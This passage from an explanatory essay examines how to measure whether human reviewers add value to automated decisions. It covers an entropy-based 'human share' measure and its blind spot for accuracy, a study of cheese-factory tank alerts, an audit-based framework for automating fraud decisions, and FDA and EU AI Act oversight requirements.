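$$-0.03\log_2 0.03 - 0.97\log_2 0.97 \approx 0.19$$

The human share is therefore about 0.19, even though the reviewer changed only 3% of decisions.

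The formula doesn't use the right answers, so it doesn't measure whether reversals are correct. Suppose the machine wrongly approves 15 of 1,000 cases and wrongly rejects another 15. A reviewer who reverses exactly those 30 decisions gets the same result as one who reverses 15 approvals and 15 rejections at random.

| | Reverses the errors | Reverses at random |
|---|---|---|
| Human share | 0.19 | 0.19 |
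| Machine errors corrected | 30 | about 1 |
| Right decisions spoiled | 0 | about 29 |
| Errors left | 0 | about 58 |

The random reviewer nearly doubles the number of errors but gets the same score as the perfect reviewer, so any use of the measure also needs an accuracy test. Douer and Meyer's experiment supports this. Students given unclear lengths and a strong detector had a human share of 46%, compared with 12% under the best strategy, and their extra influence made the results worse.

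The measure can overstate human influence in alert queues. If an organization calculates it from alerts alone and records each one only as "flagged", the machine's output never varies and the human share is always 1. Including unflagged cases fixes this, but random choices can still produce a high share. In the hospital example, a nurse who acted on a random 10% of the alerts and on no unflagged patients would have a share of about 0.6.

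A low share also doesn't mean that someone is doing a bad job. In *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019) studied an alert in an Israeli cheese factory that tells the operator when a milk tank is empty and ready to clean. Only about one alert in 4,000 is false, but cleaning a full tank ruins the milk. Checking a tank takes 15 minutes and delays production. Operators thought that their own judgment of whether a tank was empty was right about 90% of the time. At that accuracy, even when an operator believes the tank is full, the alert is still about 99.8% likely to be right, so the cheapest policy is to follow it every time.

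Under that policy the operator's share is zero. Yet when Douer and colleagues described a case in which an operator followed a false alert and ruined about 2,000 liters of milk, the shift supervisor and two managers held the operator fully responsible. They interviewed only a handful of people at one factory, but the case shows how a person can be blamed for a decision that the alert effectively determined.

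The model also leaves out time. Douer and Meyer find that a person who must approve each action and a person who can only veto it may have the same share. That can be true if the person always has time to respond. In an overloaded queue, the actions the person doesn't get to are held up if they need approval but go ahead if the person can only veto them. The model also assumes that people's behavior stays stable, so to detect fatigue, an organization has to recalculate the share at different times.

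### Tying automation to fresh audits

If tests show that reviewers add little, an organization may want to automate some decisions openly. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proposes a way to decide which ones. In this framework, software gives each payment a fraud score, approves low scores, blocks high ones, and sends the rest to analysts. The score only ranks payments. Permission to act on it depends on recent evidence, in four steps:

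1. The organization audits a random share of payments, including those the software handled automatically. The right answers may take days or weeks to arrive.
2. For each possible threshold, it calculates an upper limit on the error rate from the completed audits.
3. It adds an allowance for how much the error rate could have risen since then. The older the audits, the larger the allowance.
4. It automates a group of payments only if the total is within the maximum error rate it has set. Analysts review everything else.

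For example, on one day of a test on online payments, the record showed 85 errors in 6,643 completed audits, or 1.3%. The upper limit on the error rate was 1.91%, below the maximum of 2%, so the software could approve 2,777 of that day's 3,267 payments (85%). Analysts had to review the other 490 and audit 308 of those the software approved, so they looked at 24% of the day's payments.

That calculation assumed no change since the audits, which were 15 days old on average. If the organization had assumed that fraud among these payments could rise by 0.01 percentage points a day, the total would have been about 2.06% and this threshold would have failed. Deng proves that past audits can't guarantee today's error rate without an assumption of this kind, so managers have to choose one. Allowing for a rise of 0.05 points a day cut the average share of online payments that were automated from 84%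 to 5%.

Auditing more cases can either reduce or increase analysts' work. When the organization audited 5% of the online payments, analysts had to review 27% of all payments, because there was too little evidence to automate more. Auditing 10% reduced this to about 23%, but auditing 30% raised it to nearly 38%, because the audits took up the analysts' time. Averages can also hide overload. In a test on card transactions, analysts reviewed 46% of cases on average, but in the busiest 5% of periods they had to review all of them.

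Deng used public datasets and simulated the audits, so nobody yet knows how well the framework would work with real analysts. The framework also counts reviews but not how long each one takes. More fundamentally, it checks the software's decisions carefully but doesn't test the analysts who get everything else. If they respond the same way to fraud and honest payments, sending them a case isn't a safe fallback. An organization using the framework would still need planted cases or another way to test its analysts.

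### Official tests in the United States and the European Union

Under *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), clinical software is exempt from medical device regulation only if it meets four criteria. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it. The FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language how the software works, how well it performed in studies, and which of the patient's data are missing.

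Software for urgent decisions fails this criterion because the clinician is unlikely to have time for an independent review. The guidance gives a sepsis alert as an example of a device, while drug interaction warnings can escape regulation if they meet all four criteria. But the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA hasn't settled when a decision counts as time-critical.

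The FDA is right that a person needs time to review a recommendation, but it considers how urgent the decision is and largely ignores how many other recommendations that person has to review. A doctor who gets dozens of drug warnings a day may have no more time for each one than a nurse has for a sepsis alert, even if the warnings aren't urgent.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its outputs and stop it. These duties don't apply yet because an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on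 AI Enters Into Force*, that the amendment had taken effect.

It is unclear how anyone will check compliance with human oversight requirements. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare checklists with experiments that measure whether overseers catch errors. Checklists are cheap but may not show that oversight works, while experiments are expensive and their results may not carry over to other workplaces. They warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, interprets effective oversight as involvement with "a tangible, positive impact on outcomes". Showing such an impact would require comparing outcomes with and without the reviewer.

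As written, neither the FDA's criterion nor Article 14 specifies how well reviewers must separate true alerts from false ones or limits how many alerts they may receive. A hospital could give Reviewer B a clear explanation of every alert, training on automation bias and a stop button, and B might still act on 10% of the true alerts and 10% of the false ones.
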